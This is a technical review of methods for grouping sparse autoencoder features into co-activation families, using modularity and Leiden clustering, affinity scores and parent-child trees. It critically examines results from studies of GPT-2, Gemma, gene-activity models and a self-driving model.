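$$Q = \sum_c \left[ \frac{e_c}{m} - \gamma \left( \frac{K_c}{2m} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $e_c$ is the number of links inside family $c$, $m$ is the number of links in the graph, and $K_c$ is the sum of the members' link counts. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the family. The second is the share expected if links were placed at random while every feature kept its link count. The resolution $\gamma$ sets how far a family's share must exceed the expected share, and higher values give more, smaller families.

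Finding the best possible grouping is too slow for a large graph, so researchers use approximate methods. The older Louvain algorithm starts with every feature alone and moves features one at a time to whichever family raises the score most. When no move helps, it merges each family into a single point and repeats the process on the smaller graph. Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, found a serious flaw in this method. A feature that connects two halves of a family can move to another family, leaving the halves with no link between them. Once the family has become a single point, the algorithm cannot separate the halves. In their tests, up to 16% of the groups Louvain produced were disconnected and up to 25% were badly connected.

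Their replacement, the Leiden algorithm, adds a refinement step before it shrinks the graph. This step splits each family into single features, then merges them again only within that family and only where the links are strong enough. Pieces that do not rejoin become separate points in the smaller graph and can later move to different families. Traag and colleagues prove that every family Leiden returns is connected. The algorithm makes some choices at random, so repeated runs on the same graph can give somewhat different families.

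Leiden does not solve a problem with modularity itself, which tends to merge small families in large graphs. Take two families of four features in the 1.3-million-link graph above. At a resolution of 1, merging them raises modularity if they share more than 0.16 links, so a single stray link is enough. An alternative score, the Constant Potts Model, avoids this by using a fixed density:

$$\sum_c \left[ e_c - \gamma\, \frac{n_c (n_c - 1)}{2} \right]$$

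where $n_c$ is the number of features in the family. With $\gamma$ at 0.1, two families merge only if more than a tenth of the possible links between them exist, whatever the size of the graph.

No resolution value is correct in general. Maximizing modularity will find communities even in a random graph, so getting families from Leiden is not evidence that the dictionary has any. A fairer test would shuffle the firing records, repeat the procedure and compare the results. Researchers usually discard the smallest groups, since a family of two or three features saves a reader little work.

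### Features that fire almost everywhere

Some features are on in so much text that they link to nearly everything. Suppose two unrelated features are each on in 900 of 1,000 blocks. They will share about 810 blocks by chance, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.82, far above the 0.29 of the related pair in the worked example, while phi would be 0. Jaccard gives a low score to a frequent feature paired with a rare one, but it can give a high score to two frequent features that are unrelated. This is probably why Winnicki and colleagues' chapter graph, which used Jaccard, had so few links within chapters.

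Clarke and colleagues ran into this problem in Gemma 2 2B, where many features fire on the marker at the start of a text. This created such strong links between those features that the researchers had to exclude special markers from the counts. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) also reports "first-token" features that confounded its co-activation results. In GPT-2, several of the features with the most links had decoder directions similar to the vectors the model uses to represent position. These features probably track a token's position and have little to do with its meaning.

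One remedy is to adjust the counts. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides them by how often the features fire, then applies a cutoff and builds tree-shaped families. Another remedy is to remove generic features first. Winnicki and colleagues compared firing in their biology textbook with firing in one history and one geology textbook, which helped them exclude features for punctuation, grammar and general textbook prose. They then checked automatically whether each remaining feature's concept was visible in the biology text and belonged there.

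Removing frequent features makes families easier to read, but it also leaves out part of the model's computation. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped every feature that fires on more than 1% of tokens. In preliminary tests, switching such features off made the model's output incoherent.

### Clusters in GPT-2 and Gemma

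Clarke and colleagues counted how often features fired on the same token and scored each pair by Jaccard similarity. They raised the similarity cutoff for linking features until the largest connected component had at most 200 features, then treated each component of two or more features as a cluster. They did this for GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 features and for Gemma 2 2B dictionaries at several sizes and levels of sparsity.

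A cluster of eight features in GPT-2's first layer shows how looking at a family can correct a single feature's label. Seven of the features each respond to one day of the week. The eighth, the "hub", fires most strongly on Tuesday tokens, so on its own it looks like a second Tuesday feature. But GPT-2 has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, and the hub fires on day names without the space. On "Friday" with no space, both the hub and the Friday feature fire. No two of the day features fire together, so they are in the same family because each fires with the hub.

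In Gemma, a cluster for the word "of" after an expression of quantity has one feature for "some of" and another for "all of". Both fire on quantities in between, with the first stronger on "many of" and the second stronger on "almost all of". Other clusters seem to reflect ambiguity. One GPT-2 cluster has separate features for "how" as a question ("How did you guys meet?") and "how" as a degree ("how difficult this issue is"). Several of its features fire at once on phrases that could be read either way, such as "how I train you". In both clusters, the individual labels are roughly right, but the relative strengths of the features carry information that is missing from any single label.

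The method also missed obvious members. The month cluster in GPT-2 has no feature for May, although the dictionary has one. In Gemma, a cluster for number words covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a probe to find the direction for number words and compared every feature with it. The feature for "one" rarely fired alongside the others, but it was the closest match in the dictionary, so grouping by direction might have included it.

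These cases came from a search for interpretable clusters, so they show that such families exist but not how common they are. In Gemma, clusters were generally harder to interpret, and the features that fired most strongly on a cluster's text were often outside the cluster.

Clarke and colleagues also found that as dictionaries grew, pairs of features fired together on fewer tokens and clusters became smaller. Feature splitting is a likely explanation, since a single "red circle" feature can replace separate "red" and "circle" features that used to fire together. If the trend continues, counting co-activation by token will find the fewest families in the largest dictionaries, where readers need them most. The trend may not continue for every kind of cluster, since an ambiguous word might still activate several features at once.

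### Families for countries and relations

Deng and colleagues tested whether features that fire together also have a joint effect. They gave Gemma 2 2B short prompts, such as three examples of countries and their capitals followed by an unfinished sentence about the capital of China. For each token, they took the five strongest features at every layer. They linked two features in neighboring layers if their strengths correlated above 0.9 across the prompt, removed frequent features, and took the connected components as families. These families therefore span multiple layers, unlike those in most other studies.

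A correlation over one short prompt is a weak criterion. If two features fire only on the same single token, their correlation is exactly 1. Many of the links for China may therefore exist only because both features fire on the word "China". Deng and colleagues also set each family's features to zero and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Usually two or three families had much larger effects than the rest.

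With the China family switched off, the model still answered with capitals, but of other countries. Its top answer changed from "Beijing" at 97% to "Madrid" at 39%, followed by "Warsaw" and "Rome". With the capital-city family switched off, "the" became the most likely next word, and "China" was slightly more likely than "Beijing".

The researchers then switched off the family for what the prompt asked about and amplified a different one. For instance, they could replace China with Nigeria (a change of concept), replace currency with capital city (a change of relation), or do both. They used new prompts with different wording, and counted a success when the model gave the answer that fitted the amplified family. The success rates were:

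| Change | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| Relation | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

Results on Gemma 2 9B were similar for country facts (93%, 97% and 92%). Verbs were much harder, and changing the relation alone could not steer the model to a synonym, an antonym or the past tense. Deng and colleagues suggest that these relations, unlike languages and capital cities, have no fixed set of answer words for a family to promote.

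For comparison, they repeated the country experiment using only the feature whose removal had the largest effect. Success fell to 83% for both concepts and relations separately, and to 75% for the two together. This is direct evidence that a family can control behavior better than its best member. However, part of the advantage may come from intervening at many layers instead of one. Testing an equally large set of individually strong features would help separate the two explanations.

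The families were also fairly specific. Switching off the country families left accuracy at 100% on verbs and on other country questions, and lowered it to 93% on translation. Switching off the verb families lowered accuracy on every task to between 63% and 73%.

Deng and colleagues chose the families for each concept and relation by hand, partly from their effects on the output, and combined several families when a single family did not work. Labels were a poor guide to which families mattered. None of the families from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, so a keyword search through the labels would have missed them, and some families for "beautiful" included features labeled as being about Scotland.

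### Modules in models of gene activity

Kendiukhov (2026, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*) applied the PMI and Leiden method to Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on records of gene activity in single cells. Each cell corresponds to a text and each gene to a token. Kendiukhov trained a dictionary for every layer, which gave 82,525 working features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT.

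A feature counted as on at a position (one gene in one cell) if it was among the 32 strongest there. In Geneformer, Kendiukhov computed PMI over about four million positions and kept links that would be unlikely in shuffled data ($p < 0.001$). Leiden clustering at a resolution of 1 then produced 141 families across Geneformer's 18 layers and 76 across scGPT's 12. The six families in Geneformer's first layer matched broad areas of cell biology: cell division, immune signaling, metabolism, protein production, protein quality control, and cell structure and adhesion.

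These families are far larger than Clarke and colleagues' clusters. Geneformer's first layer has 4,608 features, so its six families average more than 700 each. They are this large partly because the graph has so many links. With four million positions, even a slight tendency to fire together can pass a significance test, and the first layer kept about 446,000 links, or 4% of all possible pairs. Under plain modularity at a resolution of 1, two groups of 20 typical features would merge if they shared more than about 17 of the 400 possible links. A stricter cutoff or a higher resolution would probably have produced smaller families.

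Such broad families are weak evidence about any one member's function. Between 95% and 98.5% of the features that matched no known biological category shared a family with features that did, but Kendiukhov points out that this is almost unavoidable when 6 to 12 families cover at least 96% of a layer. Features may also fire together for statistical reasons unrelated to biology. When Kendiukhov clustered the unmatched features by their most strongly activating genes instead, only 2% to 3% formed groups of their own.

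The decoder directions barely reflected the families. Pairs of features from the same family were more similar in direction than pairs from different families, but the averages differed by only 0.075 standard deviations. A UMAP of the directions showed no visible structure, so Kendiukhov drew the co-activation graph instead.

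## Concept lobes and how far different groupings agree

Kendiukhov's gene-activity families were barely reflected in the decoder directions. Li and colleagues found a clearer link between feature activity and direction in a language model. They were inspired by animal brains, where neurons that work together often sit together, as in the regions for speech and sound. They called a large group of features that fire in the same documents a "lobe", and tested whether the features in a lobe also have similar directions.

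### Two lobes and three lobes in Gemma

The study used a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, about halfway through the model. On average, 41 features fire on a token. Li and colleagues ran the model on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a public collection of code, scientific papers, chat logs and other text. They took at most 1,024 tokens from each document, or four blocks of 256, so the counts cover up to 200,000 blocks. For each pair of features, they computed an affinity from the number of blocks in which both fired, then ran spectral clustering on the affinities. The clustering did not use decoder directions, so it did not force features in the same lobe to have similar directions.

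With the phi coefficient and two lobes, the dictionary splits roughly in half. One lobe is most active on code and mathematics, the other on English prose. Using three lobes mainly splits the prose lobe into one for short messages and dialogue (such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings) and another for scientific papers.

These descriptions come from a further run of 10,000 documents. For each block, the researchers noted which lobe had the largest share of its features firing, then tallied the results by document type. "Code and math" therefore describes where a lobe is more active than the other lobes. It does not describe each of the lobe's thousands of features, so a reader could not use it to guess what any one of them does.

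The researchers also tried the Jaccard, Dice, overlap and simple matching scores. The lobe boundaries moved, but all five affinity scores produced a code and math lobe.

### Testing lobes against directions

The first test compares two groupings of the same features, one from co-activation and one from spectral clustering on cosine similarity. The score is adjusted mutual information (AMI):

$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{\tfrac{1}{2}(H_A + H_B) - E[I]}$$

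Here $I$ is the mutual information between the two groupings, $H_A$ and $H_B$ are their entropies, and $E[I]$ is the mutual information expected between random groupings with the same family sizes. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Subtracting $E[I]$ matters most when there are many families. Without it, two random groupings of 16,384 features into 100 families each would score about 0.08.

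For the second test, Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on 80% of the features to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction, then tested it on the rest. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy within each lobe, so that always guessing the larger lobe scores no better than chance.

Each test needs a null model, a version of the data without the link being tested. For AMI, the researchers shuffled the labels of the direction-based groups among the features, and the real score was 954 standard deviations above the shuffled ones. For the classifier, they replaced the decoder directions with random ones, and the real accuracy was 74 standard deviations above the accuracy with random directions.

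### How large the agreement is

Those figures leave no doubt that a link exists, but they say little about its strength. A standard deviation here measures how much the null scores vary, and with thousands of features they hardly vary at all. For two groupings of $n$ features into equal halves, the standard deviation of AMI under shuffling is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\; n \ln 2}$$

For 16,384 features this is about 0.00006, so even an AMI of 0.001 would be 16 standard deviations above chance.

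Li and colleagues plotted the real scores but did not print the values. The AMI axis in their histogram ends a little beyond 0.06, and 954 times 0.00006 is also about 0.06, so the real AMI is probably close to 0.06 out of a maximum of 1. The accuracy axis starts near 0.5, which suggests that the tests used two lobes. Two ways of splitting the features in half with an AMI of 0.06 would agree on about 64% of features, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers also varied the number of groups up to about a thousand, and AMI always stayed below 0.3.

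The classifier did better. The axis of its plot runs from 0.5 to just past 0.8, so it probably placed about four in five features in the correct lobe.

An accuracy of 0.8 is compatible with an AMI of 0.06. A decoder direction in this model has 2,304 entries and can reflect many contrasts besides the one between code and prose. The classifier learns that contrast from its training labels, but clustering has no labels and divides the features by whichever contrasts dominate the cosines. Decoder directions therefore contain a good deal of information about when features fire, but clustering them does not recover the co-activation families.

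In a check that needs no clustering, described in the study's appendix, the researchers computed the phi coefficient between each feature and its nearest neighbors by cosine similarity. Closer neighbors had higher phi coefficients than randomly chosen features, and the difference was clearer at layer 12 than at layer 0.

### What random directions can and cannot rule out

Mendel argues in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that the positions of features matter. Evidence that features are not arranged randomly supports this argument, but the test is weak, because any relation between a feature's direction and when it fires is enough to reject a random arrangement.

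One such relation would arise even without distinct lobes. Suppose the activations for code tokens all share a component that prose tokens lack. Features that help reconstruct code tokens will tend to include a little of that component, which the classifier can detect. The features might then shade gradually from code to prose, but spectral clustering would still return two lobes because the user asked for two. Ruling this out would require a different null model, such as simulated features spread evenly from code to prose. The study's tests also do not show whether two, three or thirty is the right number of lobes.

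Li and colleagues published the work in the journal Entropy in March 2025, and wrote in that version that they had not explained why the structure forms. They also studied two other scales: small parallelograms of related concepts, such as Austria and Vienna with Switzerland and Bern, and the overall shape of the cloud of features, which is far more stretched in some directions than a random cloud would be.

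### Why direction and firing can disagree

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how, in dictionaries that keep only the $k$ largest strengths, a feature can learn a decoder direction that matches a concept and still rarely fire. Firing depends on the encoder, and the feature's strength may almost never rank among the top $k$. Grouping by direction would put this feature with its neighbors, but grouping by co-activation would have almost no firing data to use.

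*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* compared cosine similarity with four affinities based on firing, using known groups of color, weekday and temperature features. The researchers took the top three features from each group and scored every pair. The conditional probability that one feature fires given that the other does and the Ising coupling separated the groups most cleanly. The Ising coupling estimates how strongly two features are directly linked after accounting for their links with other features. Cosine similarity missed the groups, and the correlation between firing strengths also failed to separate them.

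Nine features are too few to settle which affinity is best in general, but the result casts doubt on choosing one by how closely it matches the decoder directions. Li and colleagues found phi the best of their five scores on that basis. If the directions themselves miss a family, matching them is not a reason to prefer a score.

### Families from graphs of nearby tokens

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, grouped features by the pattern of text around their firings. They used 2,048 features from layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and about 79,000 tokens of text generated from templates. The templates covered 13 kinds of writing, including code, web addresses, email headers and passages in four foreign languages. The method has four steps:

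1. For each feature, find the places where it fires more strongly than its median, and collect the tokens nearby.
2. Make a graph of the 30 most frequent tokens, with a link between any two that appear together at least three times.
3. Give each token a number based on how often it appears with the others. Replace that number with a weighted average of its neighbors' numbers, and do this three times.
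4. Count how many tokens have each number. Two features are similar if their counts are similar.

The third step compares graphs using a variation on the Weisfeiler–Lehman method. It ignores which tokens are in the graphs, so features for French words and German words can count as similar if their graphs have the same shape. The researchers then reduced the similarities to two dimensions and used k-means to group the features into ten families.

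To evaluate the families, they classified each feature by whether its tokens were mostly symbols, letters, digits or a mixture. Purity is the share of features that match the most common type in their family. Alphabetic purity is the same figure for families where letters are the most common type, and is zero if there are none. They also computed the adjusted Rand index, which checks every pair of features to see whether two groupings agree on putting them together or apart, and corrects for chance. Like AMI, it is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The averages over ten runs of k-means were:

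| Basis for grouping | Overall purity | Alphabetic purity | Adjusted Rand index with graph families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token graphs | 0.757 | 0.500 | – |
| Token graphs, links removed | 0.754 | 0.000 | 0.088 |
| Token graphs, starting numbers shuffled | 0.768 | 0.584 | 0.618 |
| Decoder directions | 0.754 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Token frequencies | 0.853 | 0.755 | 0.208 |
| Token co-occurrence counts | 0.769 | 0.729 | 0.030 |
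| Overlap of top tokens | 0.839 | 0.658 | 0.190 |

Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues emphasize the alphabetic family, which the graph method found and grouping by direction did not. However, overall purity differed little between the two methods. Symbols were the most common type in all ten direction-based families, so their purity of 0.754 is the share of symbol features in the sample. A single family containing all 2,048 features would score the same. The graph method scored 0.760 in the main run, meaning about a dozen more features matched their family's type. Simply comparing token frequencies did much better, as the researchers acknowledge.

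The last column matters more here. An adjusted Rand index of 0.002 means the graph families and the direction families are almost unrelated. For comparison, two ways of splitting the features in half that agree on 64% of them, as estimated for the Gemma lobes, would score about 0.08. The graph families also had little in common with the families from token co-occurrence counts, with an index of 0.030, though both methods start from the same text around the same firings. So two reasonable summaries of a feature's context can lead to very different families, even when neither uses decoder directions.

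### Driving features under two algorithms

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) found much higher agreement in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, but they kept the affinity the same. Their model plans a car's path from a front camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). They trained a 384-feature dictionary on the model's last layer before it proposes paths, and recorded which features fired on each of 106,360 driving scenes.

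They kept the 258 features that fired on between 0.5% and 50% of scenes, linked pairs with a phi coefficient of at least 0.35, and took connected components of three or more features as families. This gave four families with 161 features in total:

| Features | Scenes with the strongest activity |
|---|---|
| 64 | Stopped or moving slowly, going straight |
| 36 | Slow left turn |
| 34 | Fast, going straight |
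| 27 | Slow right turn |

Gagvani and colleagues then assigned each scene to its most active family and each family to its most common route instruction. This recovered the correct instruction for 98.3% of scenes. The result shows that the families reflect real structure in the model, but the instruction is one of the model's inputs, so the model already had this information. The difference between slow and fast driving also comes partly from the input, which includes the car's recent speed.

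As a check, the researchers repeated the grouping with an algorithm that maximizes modularity and needs no threshold. They matched each new family to the old one it overlapped most, and 94.3% of features had the same label both times. This is good evidence that the families do not depend on the choice of algorithm. The comparison does not test whether decoder directions would give the same families, because both algorithms used the same correlations.

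Changing the threshold made a bigger difference than changing the algorithm. At 0.20, chaining joined 238 features into one family. At 0.40, there were six families, two of them with only three features each. The four main families were still recognizable at 0.40 but had lost between 15% and 33% of their members. A summary such as "slow left turn" would still fit after that change, even though the family's exact list of features would be different.

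### When an extra word changes which features fire

Co-activation also depends on the wording of the text. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested how preceding adjectives affect a noun's features. One might expect "yellow shovel" to keep the features for "shovel" and add some for "yellow". Sufficiently large dictionaries do behave this way on artificial data, where the researchers knew the true features and could combine them at will.

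For the test on real models, they wrote 200 sequences that start with a noun in a fixed sentence ("This is a shovel") and add up to five adjectives. They looked only at the features that fired on the noun itself. If $F(t_0)$ is the set of features that fire on the bare noun and $F(t_k)$ the set that fires after $k$ adjectives, the share lost is

$$R_k = \frac{|F(t_0) \setminus F(t_k)|}{|F(t_0)|}$$

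In Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, this share was typically between 20% and 60%. It rose with each adjective and often with depth in the model. The trends were broadly similar across models of up to 27 billion parameters.

Bolik and colleagues found that in the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself, so the model may already have used them. About 80% of these had an encoder input near zero on the noun at the layer where they disappeared, and few had a clearly negative one, so most had faded without being strongly suppressed. Absorption, where a specific feature replaces a general one, probably explains only part of the loss, since dictionaries designed to reduce absorption showed similar trends. In dictionaries that keep exactly $k$ features per token, some loss is unavoidable whenever an adjective adds new ones.

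How much this affects families depends on how researchers count co-activation. Suppose an adjective switches off 40% of a noun's features, each independently of the others. Two features that both fired on the bare noun will then both fire only 36% of the time when the adjective is present. A family built from a few prompts in one fixed format, like those of Deng and colleagues, could therefore change if the prompts had an extra adjective. The Gemma lobes should be less sensitive to this problem than families based on single tokens, because their counts average over many wordings in a large and varied body of text, and each block of 256 tokens gives a feature many chances to fire.

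By the same arithmetic, reading a family is more reliable than reading one of its members. If a family has eight features on the noun and each independently has a 40% chance of disappearing, about five will remain on average, and all eight will disappear less than once in a thousand cases. Real losses are probably correlated, which would weaken this advantage. It is risky to conclude that the model no longer represents a concept because one feature is inactive, and somewhat less risky if the whole family is.

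Bolik and colleagues also used the sets of active features to sort words into human categories such as birds. Their best result was worse than the best from the model's ordinary word embeddings. Overlap between active sets also had almost no relation to how typical of a category people judge an example to be, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. Features that fire together may therefore form a family that is faithful to the model but that a person would not have chosen.

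### Checking that a family is not an artifact

Li and colleagues shuffled labels, which tests whether two existing groupings are related. Testing whether the data contain families at all requires repeating the grouping procedure on permuted firing records. A good way to permute them is to shift each feature's entire record by a random number of blocks. This preserves how often the feature fires and how its firings bunch together, but breaks its timing relative to other features. Shuffling every block separately would also break up the bunches, so chance overlaps would vary less than they do in real text and too many families would look significant. If the permuted data give families of similar size and modularity, the original families are probably a product of the method.

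How much a repeat with different random seeds tests depends on which steps are rerun. When Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues reran k-means with ten seeds, overall purity varied by only about 0.002. This shows only that the final step is stable, because everything before it was fixed. When they changed the settings for building the graphs, purity ranged from 0.655 to 0.812. They also repeated the analysis on text made up only of Python code and got almost the same families, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.944. Such close agreement is odd for families that are supposed to reflect languages and scripts, since the new text had no Spanish or Japanese prose. The grouping may depend more on general properties of a feature, such as how often it fires, than on what it responds to.

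The hardest test of a grouping is to retrain the dictionary from a new starting point, but the lobe, graph and driving results each come from a single trained dictionary. Researchers running this test first have to match features across the two dictionaries, and one-to-one matching gives every feature a partner, however poor. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions can pick the same partners even when few pairs are closely aligned. The comparison therefore needs a minimum similarity, such as the cosine of 0.7 that Lim and colleagues used, and a count of the features that fall below it. Researchers can then check whether features that shared a family in the first dictionary have partners that share one in the second.

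A second affinity can show what kind of family the first one found. The two can disagree without either grouping being wrong, since features can fire together without having similar effects on the output. A family summary should therefore state which affinity produced the family, because "fires in the same documents" and "points the same way" support different conclusions. The features on which the two affinities disagree are also worth reading individually. In Clarke and colleagues' number family, comparing the affinities revealed the missing feature for "one".

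## Families with a general parent and specific children

Phi, Jaccard similarity and cosine similarity are symmetric, so they don't show which of two features is more general. Suppose a feature for galaxies fires on 1,000 paper abstracts, a feature for spiral galaxies fires on 100, and both fire on 90. The galaxies feature fires on 90% of the abstracts where the spiral feature fires, but the spiral feature fires on only 9% of the abstracts where the galaxies feature fires. This imbalance suggests that the galaxies feature is the parent and the spiral feature is its child. The pair's Jaccard similarity is only 0.09, low enough that a graph built from a symmetric measure might drop the link between them.

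A parent can also group the features that a concept has split into. Features for spiral, dwarf and elliptical galaxies may rarely fire on the same abstract, but each fires alongside the galaxies feature. The parent has to be reasonably selective, though, because a feature that fires on 90% of all abstracts would fire on about 90% of any unrelated feature's abstracts by chance.

### A spanning tree over paper abstracts

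*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, by O'Neill, Ye and colleagues, builds families from these shares. Its dictionaries decompose embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts, here the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers. Each field had separate dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 features, with 16, 32 and 64 features firing per abstract. GPT-4o labeled the features, and a smaller model used each label to predict which unseen abstracts would make the feature fire. Only features whose labels predicted well could join a family. The method then has seven steps:

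1. Count the abstracts on which each pair of features fires together.
2. Divide each count by how often each of the two features fires. This gives two shares per pair. Discard shares below 0.1, so that in the galaxies example 0.90 survives and 0.09 does not.
3. Build a maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the greatest total weight that connects the features without forming a loop. Suppose a third feature, for rotation curves, fires on 60 abstracts, 54 of them with galaxies (0.90) and 30 with spiral galaxies (0.50). The tree keeps both links to the galaxies feature and drops the weaker link, which would close a loop.
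4. Point each link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one.
5. Start at each feature that has no arrow pointing to it and follow the arrows as far as they go (a depth-first search). The features along the way form a family, and each branch forms a smaller family inside it.
6. Remove the parents and rebuild the tree, for three rounds in all. Without the galaxies feature, the link from spiral galaxies to rotation curves returns and forms a family of its own.
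7. If two families share more than 0.6 of their combined members, keep only one.

Three rounds were enough because few new families appeared after that. A typical family has five to seven features. For example, one astrophysics family covers machine learning, with features for transformers, Gaussian processes and regression.

A search for clusters in the decoder directions also found nothing meaningful. The directions were misleading in comparisons between dictionaries too. The nearest neighbors of a feature for "Luminous Blue Variables" (LBVs) in the largest astrophysics dictionary included features for LTB models and LBGs, which have little in common with LBVs except a similar acronym.

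### How well the families hold together

To test the families, GPT-4o wrote a description of each one from its members' labels, then used it to predict which abstracts would activate the family. The F1 score combines the share of predicted activations that were real with the share of real activations that GPT-4o predicted, and a perfect score is 1. The correlation is between GPT-4o's confidence and the family's actual activation. The table gives medians for family size, F1 and correlation.

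| Field | Features in dictionary | Family size | F1 | Correlation | Parent–child ratio | Within-family ratio | Features in a clean family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics | 3,072 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 10.99 | 5.13 | 36% |
| Astrophysics | 6,144 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 11.75 | 4.72 | 31% |
| Astrophysics | 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 6.87 | 2.00 | 24% |
| Machine learning | 3,072 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 2.44 | 8.35 | 23% |
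| Machine learning | 6,144 | 5 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 3.50 | 7.33 | 30% |
| Machine learning | 9,216 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 1.22 | 1.78 | 41% |

An F1 of 0.73 is not impressive, because a model that always answers "yes" would score 0.67 if half the test abstracts activated the family. The correlations are a better guide, and they show that family descriptions lose some information. Every feature in a family had a label with a correlation of at least 0.8, but the median family description scored between 0.59 and 0.76. This comparison is rough because the tests for features and families differed somewhat.

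The parent–child ratio divides how often children fire with their parent by how often they fire with each other. It should be high in a clean hierarchy, because each child fires only when its parent does, while siblings cover different cases. The ratio does not correct for the parent's frequency, so the astrophysics ratios are weaker evidence of a hierarchy than they appear. If a parent fires ten times as often as each of its children, the ratio will be about 10 even when all the features are unrelated. The largest machine learning dictionary has a ratio of 1.22, meaning that children in its families fire together almost as often as they fire with the parent. This looks more like a cluster of related topics than a hierarchy.

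The within-family ratio compares co-occurrence inside families with co-occurrence between them. It falls to about 2 in the largest dictionaries, probably because 64 features fire on each abstract and more of them co-occur by chance. When O'Neill and colleagues weighted the counts by firing strength, two of the three machine learning dictionaries had ratios of 0.89 and 1.07, so their families were no more tightly linked than the rest of the dictionary.

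A family is "clean" if its description scores at least 0.8 on both F1 and correlation. Only 23% to 41% of features belong to a clean family, so this method cannot summarize most of the dictionary. The researchers describe the low-scoring families as mostly spurious. Families with a higher parent–child ratio tended to have better descriptions, but the relationship was weak (rank correlation of 0.22).

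### Steering a search with a family

O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether families are useful for controlling a literature search. For 50 real queries in each field, they set one of the query's active features to zero and turned up an unrelated one. A language model then compared the old and new lists of ten papers and chose, from five options, which topic had changed. As a baseline, another language model rewrote the query in words to make the same change.

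Steering single features was more accurate than rewriting the query, by about 20% when the modified query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original. To steer a family, the researchers changed every member by the same amount and used the family description as the correct option. Steering families was about as accurate as steering single features, but it was more accurate than rewriting only when turning a topic down.

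Their explanation is that suppressing a topic requires suppressing all its forms, while a search for more papers on galaxies does not need every specific galaxy feature. If so, a family is the natural unit for removing a concept, and the parent alone may be enough for adding one, though the experiment did not test the parent alone.

### Why firing together is not enough

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, use the term activation coverage for the share of a child's firings on which the parent also fires:

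$$\text{coverage}(p, c) = \frac{\text{inputs on which both } p \text{ and } c \text{ fire}}{\text{inputs on which } c \text{ fires}}$$

They argue that high coverage is necessary for a true parent but not sufficient, and give two counterexamples from GPT-2 Small. Feature 3098 in one of their dictionaries fires on about 20% of tokens and has no interpretable meaning. Its direction is close to the one along which the model's activations vary most. Most of the interpretable features they checked against it had perfect coverage, which would make it the parent of a huge and meaningless family. Correcting for its frequency would not help, because chance predicts only about 20% coverage, and perfect coverage is five times that.

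In the other case, the parent has a clear meaning. Feature 1343 responds to time words such as "today" and "morning". Coverage gives it two sensible children, including one for "Monday", but also feature 15275, which fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature fires weakly on those political words too, and coverage counts weak firings the same as strong ones. O'Neill and colleagues' filter would probably have removed feature 3098 for lack of a good label, but it would not have removed the political child, because both that feature and its parent are easy to label.

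Cao and colleagues therefore add a reconstruction condition. They train a probe to recognize the inputs on which the child fires and treat its weights as the direction $d_c^*$ of the child's concept. The score for a pair is

$$S(p, c) = \min(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p)$$

where $d_c$ and $d_p$ are the decoder directions of the child and parent. Both must point toward the concept. The time feature scores well with its two real children and badly with the political one. This condition is not enough by itself either. Feature 4002 responds to prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly", and its direction is closer to the Monday probe than the time feature's is. Coverage rules it out as the parent.

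In these dictionaries, parents and children had almost perpendicular decoder directions. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the average absolute cosine was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in an ordinary dictionary. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, describe a structure that could explain this. In it, a model represents "corgi" as the direction for "dog" plus a direction for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. If the dog feature is already firing, the corgi feature only has to add the second direction, so grouping features by direction would miss the family.

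A coverage test can also reject a true parent because of absorption. *A is for Absorption* demonstrates absorption with artificial data built from four known features, one of which can occur only when another does. The trained dictionary merges the general feature's direction into the specific entry, and the general entry stops firing when the specific feature is present. Coverage for the pair is then close to zero, even though the general feature is present whenever the specific one is. High coverage is therefore a necessary condition for a parent only in dictionaries with little absorption.

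### Learning the tree during training

Since absorption comes from training, several groups have tried to build the hierarchy into training instead of recovering it afterwards. The smallest change is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the activation from the first few hundred features alone, then from a longer list, and so on up to the full dictionary. As *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) explains, this encourages early features to be general and later ones to specialize. The ordering does not identify each feature's parent. To draw trees, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the firing strengths of two features only on tokens where the candidate child fires, and links pairs that score above 0.6. These links are still based on firing, so they can fail in the same ways as coverage.

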